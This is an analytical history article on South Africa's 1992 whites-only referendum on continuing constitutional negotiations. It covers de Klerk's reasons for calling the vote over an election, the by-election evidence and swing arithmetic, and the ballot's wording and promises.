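# South Africa's 1992 Whites-Only Referendum on Continuing Negotiations

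## Who could vote in South Africa in 1992, and what was being negotiated?

On 17 March 1992 South Africa held a referendum in which only white citizens could vote. Parliament was divided by race, and negotiations on a new constitution were already two years old. The State President, F. W. de Klerk, asked voters whether he should continue these negotiations with the organisations of the black majority, and 68.7 percent of those who cast a valid vote said yes. Two years later South Africans of every race elected a parliament together for the first time.

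Apartheid (Afrikaans for "apartness") was the system of racial rule that the National Party (NP) built after winning the white election of 1948. Earlier governments had already reserved political power and skilled work for white people. The NP turned this discrimination into a programme, as the political scientist Stuart Kaufman (2012) recounts in *The End of Apartheid*. The state sorted the population into four groups: black, white, Indian and Coloured, the South African term for people of mixed descent, most of whom speak Afrikaans. It segregated towns and public amenities, and set out to make every black person a citizen of one of several small ethnic "homelands" that were to become independent countries. Black workers in the cities would then count as foreign migrants with no claim to representation in the South African parliament. The NP also used the state to advance Afrikaners, the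 Afrikaans-speaking whites who trace their origins to Dutch settlement at the Cape. The share of Afrikaners doing white-collar work rose from about 27 percent in 1948 to 62 percent in 1980.

### Three chambers and no vote for the majority

From 1970, when the last seats for representatives of Coloured voters lapsed, only white voters elected parliament. P. W. Botha, who led the government from 1978 to 1989, changed this with a new constitution, which white voters approved in a referendum in 1983. Its preamble, in the South African Government's *Republic of South Africa Constitution Act 110 of 1983* (1983), invokes a God who "gathered our forebears together from many lands and gave them this their own". Both this wording and the constitution as a whole suited the descendants of settlers much better than the black majority.

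Parliament had three chambers. White voters elected the House of Assembly, Coloured voters the House of Representatives and Indian voters the House of Delegates. The white chamber had 178 members, the Coloured chamber 85 and the Indian chamber 45, so white members outnumbered the other two groups combined. The official parliamentary record, Hansard's *1989 Front Matter Vol15* (1989), also shows how power was divided. Each chamber had its own Ministers' Council, a sort of junior cabinet with portfolios such as education, housing and welfare. The national cabinet kept defence, policing, finance and foreign affairs. All seventeen ministers in that cabinet on 21 September 1989 were NP members of the white chamber.

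Black South Africans had no chamber. The government offered them homeland citizenship and local councils in the townships, the segregated black districts outside the cities. Kaufman calls these councils toothless. Most Coloured and Indian people also rejected the arrangement. Opponents of the new constitution formed the United Democratic Front, a coalition with close ties to the banned liberation movements, and turnout was low. In 1984, about 31 percent of registered Coloured voters and 21 percent of registered Indian voters took part in the first elections to their chambers. By 1989, the Coloured figure had fallen to 18 percent, while the Indian figure had risen slightly to 23 percent.

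The white electorate, which elected the House of Assembly, had about 3.1 million registered voters in 1989 and 3.3 million in 1992. The Mail & Guardian, in *The gatvol factor that knocked the Nats* (1989), put the NP's vote that year at six percent of all adult South Africans. The party won just over a million votes, which implies about 17 million adults, fewer than one in five of whom were registered white voters.

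### The parties and the white election of 1989

Botha fell ill in 1989, and de Klerk succeeded him as party leader and then as State President. De Klerk faced white voters in an election on 6 September that year. The Los Angeles Times, in *Ruling Party Loses 30 Seats in S. African Vote* (1989), described their choice as abolishing apartheid, strengthening it, or taking the government's middle road. Black workers responded with a nationwide strike.

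The liberal option was the Democratic Party (DP), which had absorbed the older Progressive Federal Party a few months earlier. Its parliamentary leader, Zach de Beer, read the result as a sign that more whites now accepted "one man one vote". The Conservative Party (CP) was to the right of the NP and wanted to restore apartheid in its original form. Its leader, Andries Treurnicht, was a former NP cabinet minister who had led a group of members of parliament out of the NP in 1982 because they would not accept even Botha's limited representation for Coloured and Indian people. The Herstigte Nasionale Party (HNP, "Reconstituted National Party"), an earlier breakaway from the NP, was further right and by now had almost no voters. The Afrikaner Weerstandsbeweging (AWB, "Afrikaner Resistance Movement") was a paramilitary organisation that later allied with the CP.

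| Party | Votes | Share of vote | Directly elected seats | All seats in the chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Party | 1,039,704 | 48.2% | 94 | 103 |
| Conservative Party | 680,131 | 31.5% | 39 | 41 |
| Democratic Party | 431,444 | 20.0% | 33 | 34 |
| Herstigte Nasionale Party | 5,416 | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |

Accounts of this election differ over whether the NP won 93 seats or 94, because one seat was tied on election night. In Fauresmith, a rural division of the Orange Free State, the NP and CP candidates received 4,519 votes each, and an HNP candidate received 120. That left the NP with 93 seats. A court ordered a recount, and after five months of litigation the NP candidate won by five votes, giving the party 94. The table in Hansard, drawn up on 27 September 1989, lists only 91 NP seats because two others, Ceres and Vasco, had fallen vacant when their members moved to the President's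 Council, a separate body. South African History Online's *South Africa’s electoral history timeline 1910-2009* gives 103, which includes members nominated by the State President or chosen by the elected members.

This was the NP's smallest majority since 1948, and the first time since the early 1960s that it had won less than half the white vote. Each division elected one member by simple plurality, which favoured the largest party. The NP won 57 percent of the elected seats with 48 percent of the vote, while the CP won 23 percent of the seats with 31.5 percent of the vote. The CP lost nine seats by 500 votes or fewer, including Gezina, in Pretoria, by seven votes and Vereeniging, a blue-collar town, by five. The Mail & Guardian estimated that a two percent swing to the CP from its rivals could raise it from 39 seats to more than 50.

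De Klerk called the result a "mandate for reform". John Major, then British Foreign Secretary, added the NP and DP votes together and concluded that 70 percent of white voters wanted change. His sum was right, but the result was weaker evidence for that conclusion than he suggested. In the last days of the campaign de Klerk had warned that expectations of dramatic change should be "cooled", and the possible release of Nelson Mandela had played a surprisingly small part in the debate. Lawrence Schlemmer, who directed a policy research centre at the University of the Witwatersrand, cautioned at the time that some NP voters might not follow the party into reform. White voters had chosen a government that promised some reform, but they had not been asked about legalising its armed opponents.

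The African National Congress (ANC) was the foremost of those opponents. Black professionals and intellectuals had founded it in 1912, and it spent decades on petitions and peaceful protest. The government banned it in 1960. The following year it set up an armed wing, Umkhonto we Sizwe, under Mandela, who soon went to prison. In exile the ANC grew close to the South African Communist Party and the Soviet Union. Nobody knew how much support it had, since it had never stood in an election. The Christian Science Monitor's *Players Shaping the Negotiations*, a guide to the parties from mid-1990, reported estimates from 40 to 80 percent of black people. The ANC's main black rival was Inkatha, a Zulu movement under Mangosuthu Buthelezi, who also headed the government of the KwaZulu homeland. Supporters of the two organisations were by then fighting a war over territory in Natal and around Johannesburg.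 Kaufman estimates that this fighting, together with clashes with other black groups, killed between 10,000 and 20,000 people from about 1988 to 1995, and for that reason he objects to calling the transition peaceful.

### From legalisation to the first talks

The government changed course on 2 February 1990, when de Klerk opened parliament with the *Address by the State President, Mr FW de Klerk* (1990). He lifted the bans on the ANC, the Communist Party and the Pan Africanist Congress, a rival liberation movement that had split from the ANC in 1959. He promised to free people whose only offence was membership of a banned organisation, though not those serving sentences for murder, terrorism or arson. He removed emergency restrictions on 33 other organisations and 374 former detainees, capped detention under the emergency regulations at six months, suspended executions, and announced the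 repeal of the law that segregated public amenities. His stated aim was a "totally new and just constitutional dispensation" with equal rights for every inhabitant. He cited the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe as one reason the moment was favourable. That collapse had weakened both the ANC's patrons and one of the government's oldest arguments against it.

He also said that Mandela would go free. Nine days later Mandela walked out of prison after 27 years (The Conversation, *FW de Klerk made a speech 30 years ago that ended apartheid*, 2020). Within three months the government and the ANC had held their first formal talks. The talks nearly failed to happen because police killed eleven protesters on 26 March at Sebokeng, a township south of Johannesburg, and the ANC withdrew until Mandela and de Klerk met to repair the damage.

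The early agreements dealt with the conditions for negotiating and left the constitution for later. In the Groote Schuur Minute of May 1990, the government and the ANC committed to ending violence and negotiating peacefully. They set up a working group on immunity for political offences, and the government agreed to review its security laws. In the Pretoria Minute of August, the ANC suspended armed action and the government set dates for releasing prisoners and granting indemnities. A further accord in February 1991 specified that, under the suspension, the ANC would not launch attacks, bring fighters or weapons into the country, or train anyone for combat inside it. Many ANC supporters disliked the suspension, especially because killings in the townships continued.

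In 1991 parliament repealed many of apartheid's laws, including those that restricted land ownership by race, assigned racial groups to separate residential areas, and classified every citizen by race. But the 1983 constitution, with its three-chamber parliament, remained in force, and black South Africans still could not vote in parliamentary elections.

Trust between the parties was poor. In July 1991 the journalist David Beresford published evidence that the government had been secretly subsidising Inkatha, which strengthened the ANC's suspicion that the state was fuelling the violence while it negotiated. In September twenty-six organisations nonetheless signed a National Peace Accord, which set rules of conduct for parties and security forces and created local committees to settle disputes. That cleared the way for the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA), which opened in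 December 1991 with nineteen delegations. They included the government, the NP (which had its own delegation but took the same positions as the government), the ANC, Inkatha, the DP and the governments of the four homelands that South Africa treated as independent. Buthelezi himself did not attend because the organisers had refused the Zulu king a separate delegation. The Pan Africanist Congress, on the left, and the CP and HNP, on the right, boycotted the convention. The CP, the official opposition in the white chamber with nearly a third of the white vote, therefore had no part in negotiating the constitution that would replace that chamber.

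### Power-sharing or majority rule

By this point the NP and the ANC both accepted that black South Africans would vote, but they disagreed about how much the vote should decide. According to the Christian Science Monitor, the NP wanted political protection for whites within a system based broadly on universal suffrage. The ANC wanted a nonracial democracy based on one person, one vote. The CP rejected power-sharing altogether and, after an early by-election in Natal, claimed to speak for most whites.

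In this dispute, majority rule meant government by whoever won most votes in an election open to all adults, with no guaranteed role for anyone else. Power-sharing meant a constitution that guaranteed minority parties a place in government or a say over its decisions. If one party won 60 percent of the vote and another won 20, majority rule would let the larger party govern, with the smaller in opposition until the next election. Under power-sharing, the smaller party might be entitled to cabinet posts, or its consent might be required for certain decisions, which amounts to a minority veto.

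A bill of rights protects individuals against whichever party governs, and a country can have one under either system. In his 1990 speech, De Klerk endorsed a declaration of rights that independent judges could enforce, but he argued that it would not be enough. Recognising individual rights, he said, would not make "the problem of a heterogeneous population" disappear, and a constitution that ignored this problem would be "inappropriate and even harmful". He also wanted safeguards for minorities and "national groups".

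The case for this started from the size of the Black majority (79 percent of the population in 2010, against 9 percent for whites, whose share had been shrinking). If people voted largely by race, a party of the white minority could lose every election. It would then have little of the hope that losing parties in a democracy usually have of winning the next one.

The ANC could reply that the NP had never offered anyone else the protection it now wanted. The party had filled the entire national cabinet with the support of 48 percent of white voters, or six percent of the adult population. A guaranteed share of power for whites would also carry racial categories into the new constitution and might let the beneficiaries of apartheid block attempts to undo it. The ANC's own programme, the Freedom Charter of 1955, promised equal rights to "national groups" as well as to individuals, but within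 a democratic state that made no distinction of colour. Recognising communities was therefore less of an obstacle to agreement than guaranteeing any of them a share of power.

White voters had reasons to doubt the ANC's intentions. Kaufman quotes a 1985 editorial in the ANC magazine *Sechaba* that ranked one man, one vote below the "ultimate goal" of seizing power. But at his 1964 trial, Mandela said he had fought both white and black domination. Kaufman, a severe critic of the ANC, holds that it sought its own dominance throughout the transition and equated this with democracy. The movement's violence against black rivals is evidence for that charge, but its demand for an ordinary election is not, since any party that expected to win would demand one.

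Until a new constitution took effect, however, only white voters could vote de Klerk's party out of the House of Assembly, and the Conservative Party was asking them to do so.

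## Why did de Klerk call a referendum rather than an election?

De Klerk called a referendum instead of an election because an election might have put the Conservative Party in power, which a referendum almost certainly would not do. The fullest account of his choice is Gary Sussman's doctoral thesis, *The referendum in F.W. de Klerk's war of manoeuvre* (2003), which draws on archives, newspapers and 46 interviews, including one with de Klerk. Sussman argues that de Klerk wanted a fast transition under his own control, expected the right wing to demand a new election as soon as the transition began, and promised a referendum to head off that demand. Political scientists usually find that governments turn to referendums when the ruling party is split, but on Sussman's account the NP was not deeply divided over reform.

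### A promise meant for the end of the talks

In the 1989 campaign, the NP told white voters that it would put any major constitutional change to a referendum. After de Klerk legalised the ANC, he and his chief negotiator, Gerrit Viljoen, kept repeating the promise. Sussman counts at least 23 pledges between March 1990 and January 1992, fourteen by de Klerk and nine by Viljoen. At first, they promised to hold the referendum after the parties had negotiated a constitution, so that white voters could accept or reject it.

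The promise of a referendum was meant to keep nervous supporters loyal, above all the white civil servants, soldiers and police through whom the NP ran the country. In August 1990 de Klerk told them he would not accept a constitution without "due recognition to the essential rights of Whites" or of any other group, or one that had not been put to a referendum. In February 1991 he indicated that he would renegotiate if voters rejected the negotiated constitution.

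As CODESA approached, the government also began using the promise as a bargaining tool. De Klerk and Viljoen hinted that the ANC would have to agree to terms white voters could accept. The ANC objected to a white veto, and the government replied that it would consult every population group but count the white votes separately. *De Klerk Plays Right-Wing Card In Compromise Bid*, a Christian Science Monitor article from January 1992, reported that Treurnicht wanted the government to resign if it lost such a vote, while de Klerk still said he would return to negotiations. Within a month, de Klerk had accepted Treurnicht's condition.

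The NP had planned to hold the vote in the second half of 1992, when it would have something specific to show. Its secretary general, Stoffel van der Merwe, thought September ideal. According to Sussman, this was still the plan in mid-January.

### Eight by-elections

The CP gained ground in all eight by-elections held for the white chamber between November 1989 and February 1992. It had less money than the NP, a weaker organisation and no access to the big Afrikaans newspaper groups or state broadcasting, all of which would have hurt it in a national campaign. In a by-election it could concentrate its resources on a single town and ask voters to judge the negotiations.

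The NP easily held the first two seats, Ceres and Vasco in the Cape, although the CP gained five points in one and thirteen in the other. The first shock came at Umlazi, in Natal, on 6 June 1990, four months after de Klerk lifted the bans. About 70 percent of the voters there spoke English, so the CP, an Afrikaner nationalist party, should have done badly. Instead, the NP's majority fell from 2,835 to 547, and it kept the seat only because DP supporters deserted their own candidate. The CP then challenged de Klerk to call a referendum or an election, and its speakers in parliament pressed for an election.

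The NP's by-election results improved after the ANC suspended armed action. It won Randburg comfortably in November 1990 and held Maitland, in Cape Town, in March 1991. But the CP's vote in Maitland rose from 441 to 3,152, and the NP then lost three seats in a row.

The NP first lost Ladybrand, a farming division in the Orange Free State that it had won by 70 votes in 1989. The vote on 22 May 1991 was 6,276 to 5,018. In November the party also lost Virginia, a mining town in the same province where its majority had been 47. The NP's leaders blamed mine layoffs, local violence and the state of the economy.

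The NP's loss in Potchefstroom, in the western Transvaal, was harder to dismiss. The middle-class university town had returned an NP member since 1948, and de Klerk had studied there. After the Virginia by-election, he had said that Potchefstroom would be a better test of white opinion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reformers' Hopes Ride On South African Vote*, published on polling day, reports that ten cabinet ministers campaigned in the district. It also reports that on 17 February, two days before the vote, the government announced cuts to white education that would eliminate at least 4,000 teaching jobs. Wim Booyse, a political scientist in Pretoria, called this a blunder that would almost certainly lose the NP the seat. The CP candidate, Andries Beyers, won by 9,746 votes to 7,606. The NP had won by 1,583 votes in 1989.

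De Klerk told the newspaper *Rapport* that by-elections gave a false picture because voters used them to vent local grievances. He had a point, since these by-elections covered eight of 166 seats during a drought and a recession, and the three losses were all in conservative parts of the interior. But he had also asked the voters of Maitland to strengthen his hand, and he had chosen Potchefstroom as the test. Several politicians told Sussman that the result reminded them of Wakkerstroom, a division whose by-elections had foreshadowed Jan Smuts's general election defeats in 1924 and 1948.

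The swing, meaning the percentage points of the vote that pass from one party to another, shows how far opinion had moved. Sussman gives two figures for Virginia, 7.8 percent in his account of the by-election and 18 percent in a later passage that relies on *The Star*, a Johannesburg newspaper. The smaller figure is much more plausible. The NP and CP had been almost level in Virginia in 1989, so a swing of 7.8 points would have given the CP about 58 percent, close to the 56 percent it won in both Ladybrand and Potchefstroom. A swing of 18 points would have given it about 68 percent. The Christian Science Monitor's *De Klerk Calls Test Vote on Apartheid, Threatens to Resign* also put CP support among rural Afrikaners at about 56 percent, based on the recent by-elections. Measured the same way as in Virginia, the swing was just under six points in Ladybrand and about eleven in Potchefstroom.

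### The same voters, counted two ways

In an election, the NP and DP competed for voters who favoured reform, so DP supporters' votes did not help de Klerk unless the DP stood aside. In a referendum, supporters of both parties could vote the same way, and officials would add up their votes nationwide.

The table starts from the 1989 result and moves votes from the NP to the CP. It assumes that the same people vote, that every DP voter says yes, and that the tiny Herstigte Nasionale Party joins the CP in saying no.

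| Swing from NP to CP | NP | CP | DP | Yes side (NP and DP) | No side (CP and HNP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1989 result) | 48.2% | 31.5% | 20.0% | 68.2% | 31.8% |
| 6 points (as in Ladybrand) | 42.2% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| 9 points | 39.2% | 40.5% | 20.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% |
| 11 points (as in Potchefstroom) | 37.2% | 42.5% | 20.0% | 57.2% | 42.8% |
| 18 points (*The Star*'s figure for Virginia) | 30.2% | 49.5% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 49.8% |

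In an election, a swing of 8.3 points from the NP to the CP would have brought the two parties level. A nine-point swing would have made the CP the largest party, yet Yes would still have won a referendum with 59 percent. If the whole country had swung as Potchefstroom did, de Klerk would have won a referendum by 57 to 43 percent but trailed the CP by five points in an election. Even with an 18-point swing, Yes would have won by about 9,000 votes out of 2.16 million.

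The distribution of seats would have made an election even worse for de Klerk, because the plurality system that had favoured the NP in 1989 would favour the CP once it overtook the NP. In a division of 10,000 voters that matches the nine-point row, the CP would win with 4,050 votes, against 3,920 for the NP and 2,000 for the DP. The NP and DP could have reduced their losses by agreeing not to oppose each other, as the DP did informally when it stayed out of several by-elections. But a pact would not have won them Ladybrand or Potchefstroom, where the CP took more than half of all votes. A referendum would count the 7,606 NP votes in Potchefstroom, which would have won no seat in an election, equally with votes from Cape Town.

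Analysts at the time made similar estimates. After Virginia, the political analyst Dirk Laurie told *Die Burger*, a newspaper close to the NP, that the CP could win a general election with a majority of ten to twelve seats. After Potchefstroom, The Christian Science Monitor reported that analysts disagreed about whether the NP would keep its majority, though most expected de Klerk to win a referendum. Schlemmer, by then at the state-funded Human Sciences Research Council, still thought that six in ten whites supported de Klerk. The Los Angeles Times, in *De Klerk Stakes Job on Whites' Apartheid Vote*, cited a recent poll in which 58 percent supported reform. Both figures are close to the 59 percent that remains after a nine-point swing.

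The Christian Science Monitor's *De Klerk Will Win His Gamble*, published the week before the vote, gave a more optimistic forecast of up to 63 to 37 after allowing for the Potchefstroom swing. Subtracting 11 points from the 1989 total gives only 57. Assuming instead that the NP lost 11 percent of its own voters, or about five points of the whole vote, gives 63.

The CP had also concluded that it could not win a referendum. Koos van der Merwe, one of its members of parliament, started from that premise in a 1991 paper that proposed to partition the Free State and create an Afrikaner state there.

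The evidence suggests that de Klerk was unlikely to win an election, though it does not establish Sussman's claim that he could not have won one. Laurie extrapolated the election forecast from one by-election in a mining town, and nobody knew whether voters who were angry about school fees would have risked bringing down the government. The referendum forecast was also uncertain, since it depended on NP loyalists following their leader on a question that some of them disliked. But a referendum gave de Klerk more room for error. A nine-point swing would have erased the NP's lead in an election, while defeating him in a referendum would have taken a swing twice as large.

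### A law and a habit

De Klerk could also call a referendum without asking parliament. The South African Government's *Referendums Act, 1983* (1983) let the State President order a vote by proclamation, decide who could take part and settle the form of the ballot paper. De Klerk had introduced this law as a minister under Botha. It defined a voter as someone the state classified as white, Coloured or Indian, or as a member of certain smaller groups such as the Chinese, so a president could not have used it to consult black Africans. Parliament extended the definition in the South African Government's *Referendums Amendment Act, 1992* (1992), three months after the white vote. The 1983 Act also made it an offence to conduct or publish an opinion poll on the question once the president had issued his proclamation. White voters would therefore have no published polls in the last weeks before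 the vote.

The referendum result would have no legal force. On 14 February 1992 the Department of Home Affairs finished a paper for the CODESA group discussing how to consult the inhabitants of the four "independent" homelands. The paper, which appears in Working Group 4's *Testing the Will of the People* (1992), describes a referendum as at best "a formal opinion poll". An election, by contrast, decides who sits in parliament and who governs. Six days later de Klerk gave the referendum a similar consequence by promising that he and his government would resign if they lost.

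The same paper lists three precedents. Voters in Natal voted on a draft constitution in 1909, white voters decided in 1960 whether South Africa should become a republic, and in 1983 they approved the three-chamber parliament. Sussman traces de Klerk's idea to the last two. For decades NP leaders had promised to create a republic only with broad popular consent, so that voters attached to the British Crown could still support the party at elections. H. F. Verwoerd, then prime minister, held the promised vote in 1960, and Botha introduced the legislation for it. When the CP broke away in 1982, de Klerk led the NP in the Transvaal, where the new party was strongest, and he urged Botha to respond with a referendum.

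The 1983 vote gave de Klerk two reasons for confidence. Botha won with 66 percent even though the liberal Progressive Federal Party called for a No vote because the new constitution excluded black people. Many of its supporters voted Yes anyway, and in 1992 the liberals would be on the government's side from the start. The right had also misread a by-election before the 1983 vote as a sign that the No side would win, as *Die Beeld*, another newspaper sympathetic to the NP, reminded its readers in March 1991.

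Sussman's account of where the idea came from is persuasive because the same men handled the law each time. It is harder to show that the precedents mattered as much as the 1989 election results, because a leader who had never heard of the 1960 referendum could have worked out from those results that he should avoid an election.

### One day in February

Potchefstroom voted in the by-election on Wednesday 19 February 1992, and de Klerk announced the referendum in parliament on Thursday 20 February. Sussman dates the by-election to 17 February and the NP caucus meeting, where de Klerk told his members of parliament his plan, to the following morning, but both dates are two days too early. The Christian Science Monitor gave 19 February as the by-election date in a report published that day, and the Los Angeles Times put the by-election on the Wednesday and the announcement on the Thursday.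 South African History Online's *20 February 1992* also gives 20 February for the announcement. Accounts that give 21 February probably use the date of the newspapers that reported it.

De Klerk moved so quickly because he had thought about a referendum beforehand. Leon Wessels, an NP minister, told Sussman that Dawie de Villiers, the party's leader in the Cape, had warned de Klerk to expect defeat in Potchefstroom and had suggested "shock therapy". At the caucus, de Klerk mentioned two alternatives to a referendum: a general election and waiting for the mood to improve. The caucus debated little and did not vote. De Klerk later said it would have rejected the referendum if he had let it decide, and one member recalled colleagues who would rather have waited.

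This is hard to reconcile with Sussman's claim that the party was united. Most likely, NP members agreed about negotiating but disagreed about taking such a risk in a recession. André du Toit, a political scientist at the University of Cape Town, suspected at the time that dissent within the party had pushed de Klerk to call a vote that would rally the waverers. NP officials also feared that members in vulnerable seats would defect to the CP. A referendum at least gave these members time, since their seats were safe unless de Klerk lost.

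Waiting was also risky. The NP held 104 of the 178 seats by The Christian Science Monitor's count, and the law did not require another white election until 1993 at the earliest, so the CP could not force de Klerk out. But any further vacancy would bring another contest like Potchefstroom, and the ANC had little reason to make concessions to a leader who could not deliver white consent. Sussman also points to the danger of violence. The number of far-right organisations had grown from about 60 in mid-1990 to 193 by the referendum, and one analyst put the CP's support in the police at 80 percent or more. Sussman accepts that people may have exaggerated the threat, but de Klerk could not be sure of that in 1992.

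The CP wanted an election, and in parliament de Klerk dared it to win the referendum first, "and you can have your election". The party accepted the challenge that day. Its executive then voted for a boycott because hardliners foresaw defeat and hoped to deprive the result of legitimacy, but the party's members of parliament overruled the executive.

De Klerk also chose the date, 17 March, the day before the government was due to present an unpopular budget. According to Sussman, the campaign lasted 22 days. *S. Africa's Right Wing Flounders*, in the Christian Science Monitor, described the CP as unprepared and confused about its own policy.

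### Mandela's rebuke, and other explanations

Willie Esterhuyse and Sampie Terreblanche, academics who followed these events closely, thought de Klerk was trying to recover from a humiliation. At the opening of CODESA on 20 December 1991, de Klerk was scheduled to speak last, and he used his speech to attack the ANC for keeping its armed wing and failing to disclose its hidden weapons. Mandela, who had spoken first, got up again and called him the head of "an illegitimate, discredited minority regime". Even *Die Beeld* conceded that the exchange had hurt de Klerk among white voters. The journalist Ken Owen later said de Klerk was on the retreat from that day. According to Esterhuyse, the referendum allowed de Klerk to re-establish his authority and regain the initiative.

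De Klerk denied this when Sussman put it to him. Sussman doubts the denial because the Yes campaign resembled an American presidential race and concentrated on promoting de Klerk himself. This is weak evidence, since de Klerk was more popular than his party and the NP would have built its campaign around him whatever his reasons for calling the vote. The timing also counts against the theory. He had been promising a referendum since long before CODESA opened, and four weeks after the clash his party still meant to hold it late in the year. It changed the date only after the Potchefstroom by-election. Mandela's attack may still have contributed indirectly, if it made some white voters more willing to vote against the NP there.

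Others thought de Klerk called the referendum for a foreign audience. Bill Sass, a retired brigadier, told Sussman that de Klerk needed "gimmicks" to convince foreign governments that he was committed to reform, and the journalist Tim du Plessis said the vote gave de Klerk time and international goodwill. De Klerk valued that goodwill, but this does not explain why he acted the day after a by-election.

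The most hostile theory appeared in *Vote brings democracy a step closer in South Africa*, an article in the Australian socialist newspaper Green Left. It reported a consensus among the government's opponents that de Klerk had deliberately lost Potchefstroom to give himself a pretext for a referendum. The education cuts announced two days before the poll might seem to fit this theory, but he had sent ten ministers to the district and campaigned there himself, and the defeat put him at risk of losing members of his own caucus. He also didn't need a pretext, since he and Viljoen had already promised a referendum at least 23 times between them.

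## What did the ballot ask, and what were voters told it meant?

De Klerk announced the question on Monday 24 February 1992, four days after telling parliament that he would hold a vote. White voters had to say whether they supported "continuation of the reform process which the State President began on 2 February 1990", a process "aimed at a new constitution through negotiation". The question did not specify what the negotiations should produce. In speeches and party literature, De Klerk promised that black South Africans would vote but that the largest party would have to share power.

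### The wording

*The 1992 Referendum in South Africa*, a 1993 journal article, calls the question put to voters "carefully worded". The date in the question was the day de Klerk legalised the ANC, so a Yes also retroactively approved everything he had done in the two years since, including releasing Mandela. The Conservatives had long disputed his right to do any of this. In June 1990 Koos van der Merwe argued that white voters had never authorised talks with the ANC and the Communist Party, or accepted that a black person could become president. The NP could answer that in 1989 it had asked for a mandate to negotiate with all concerned about one citizenship, equal votes and the protection of minorities. Including the date allowed de Klerk to settle this dispute without naming the ANC.

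The rest of the wording was just as open to interpretation. "Reform process" covered both the repeal of segregation laws, which many whites had already accepted, and the constitutional talks, which worried them far more. "A new constitution" could mean any constitution, and "through negotiation" did not identify the other parties. In the question, De Klerk did not mention apartheid, universal suffrage or majority rule, any of which might have frightened his own supporters. He also left out power-sharing, the policy he was recommending to them.

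This made voting No awkward even for some Conservatives. The CP's moderates wanted to join the talks and bargain for a separate Afrikaner state, but they could vote against de Klerk only by voting against negotiation. Some of them still hoped that a No majority in the Free State would strengthen their claim to territory there.

### Voting on a process and voting on a settlement

Scholars of peace referendums distinguish between asking voters to approve a process and asking them to approve its outcome. Kong (2020), in *The Deliberative Mandate Referendum*, takes this distinction from Katherine Collin, who classes the 1992 vote as "process mandating", meaning that it authorised negotiators to carry on. In an outcome vote, people vote on a finished text, as white South Africans did in 1983 when parliament had already passed the three-chamber constitution.

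The same electorate can approve continued talks but reject the constitution they produce. Suppose that 68 of every 100 voters want talks to continue, 60 would accept a constitution with guaranteed power-sharing, and 45 would accept one without it. A vote on continuing talks would pass with 68 percent, whichever constitution the negotiators later signed. A vote on the constitution itself would pass only if it guaranteed power-sharing.

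The choice also affects the bargaining. A government that must bring the text back to its voters can tell the other side that the voters will reject certain terms, as de Klerk and Viljoen had been hinting to the ANC. After a process vote it loses much of that argument, but the other side can be more confident that the government will keep to what it signs. Kong lists protecting a peace process from later reversals in public opinion as one aim of such a vote. The drawback is that voters who change their minds when they see the terms don't get a second vote.

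Kong defends the 1992 vote against the usual complaints about referendums: that they ask people to decide matters beyond their competence, that politicians can manipulate them, and that they reduce complicated issues to a single choice. The defence works best against the first, since nobody needed expert knowledge of upper chambers to decide whether talks should go on. It is less convincing against the third, because a liberal who wanted majority rule and a nervous NP supporter who wanted a white veto had to give the same answer.

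The government had previously rejected this kind of vote. In June 1990 Viljoen argued that holding a referendum before there was a draft constitution would compromise the negotiations. On 27 January 1992 he still told parliament that voters would judge an "already negotiated and agreed-upon draft constitutional change", after it had been published and publicly debated. Four weeks later de Klerk put his question to voters without a draft.

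Sussman records suggestions that de Klerk called the early vote to avoid the vote he had promised on the final terms, which he was increasingly unsure of winning. The Potchefstroom defeat better explains the timing. But once he had decided to act, asking voters about the process meant he did not have to ask them about a settlement that did not yet exist and that they might not like.

### What each answer would set in motion

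De Klerk said on 24 February that a simple majority would be enough for him to proceed to "binding agreements with other parties", based on power-sharing and the protection of minority interests. He would hold a second referendum only if the settlement differed "substantially" from what he had promised. Two days later, the Christian Science Monitor's *South African Referendum Sets Up Battle for Mandate On Negotiated Settlement* (1992) reported that victory would release him from his commitment to seek white approval for the final package.

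The word "substantially" offered voters little protection. De Klerk did not say how large a difference would count, and several of his promises were too general to measure a settlement against. He would also decide whether a settlement differed enough to require another referendum, and the Conservatives could not force him to hold one.

If No won, de Klerk and his government would resign and white voters would elect a new House of Assembly, with the CP as favourite. But it was not clear that the election would settle who governed. Thabo Mbeki, the ANC's head of international affairs, said the ANC would not accept a CP victory, and that an interim government would have to replace the NP if it resigned.

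Voters therefore faced a much harsher choice than the one de Klerk had described a year earlier, when he said he would renegotiate a draft constitution if voters rejected it. A voter who favoured talks but distrusted the ANC could have used that kind of referendum to demand better terms. In March 1992 she could either trust de Klerk to get them or help bring him down. If she thought a Conservative government would be worse than a disappointing settlement, she had to vote Yes despite any doubts about the terms.

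De Klerk denied that he was giving whites a veto over constitutional change, and said that nobody could reverse the process, which had "a momentum of its own". The two claims are consistent if he believed that black South Africans would gain the vote anyway and that whites were deciding only who would negotiate for them as whites. He had described the referendum in much those terms on the day he announced it. Even so, a No vote would have removed the government from the talks, at least for a time, and no other group of voters had that power.

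### The promises

In the Mail & Guardian article *A nation born must not be allowed to die* (2012), De Klerk says he told campaign audiences that he was not asking for a "blank cheque", because the parties already broadly agreed on much of the constitution. His list of agreed points included multiparty democracy, proportional representation, a bill of rights, separation of powers, independent courts, a parliament of two houses and strong regions. It also included language and cultural rights, and community-based education for those who wanted it.

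De Klerk told the same audiences that other points were still open: the prevention of domination, effective protection of minorities, property rights, job security for public servants, a market economy, guarantees for regional and local government, and the dispersal of the president's powers. He had an interest in remembering his offer as detailed and candid, but press reports from February 1992 confirm its core elements, which were the bill of rights, separated powers, independent judges and two houses of parliament.

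The core promises were safe to make because the ANC also accepted them. The Christian Science Monitor's *South Africa's Parties Line Up on New Constitution* listed all of them except the separation of powers as points on which the NP, ANC and DP agreed. The declaration of intent that most delegations signed at CODESA in December 1991 also covered the separation of powers. It committed the signatories to universal franchise on a common voters' roll, so the government had accepted one person, one vote in writing three months before the referendum, although de Klerk kept it out of the ballot question.

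None of the core promises guaranteed whites a share of power, and a majority government could have fulfilled them all. De Klerk's promise of "two houses" left unclear whether the second chamber would be able to block legislation, as the NP wanted, or only delay it, as the ANC wanted.

### The National Party's plan of 1991

Voters could read what de Klerk meant by power-sharing in the National Party's *Constitutional Rule in a Participatory Democracy* (1991), which a party congress in Bloemfontein adopted unanimously on 4 September 1991. It accepted universal franchise and rejected discrimination "in any form". It also rejected the Westminster system, in which one party can govern alone, and proposed dividing power at every level of government.

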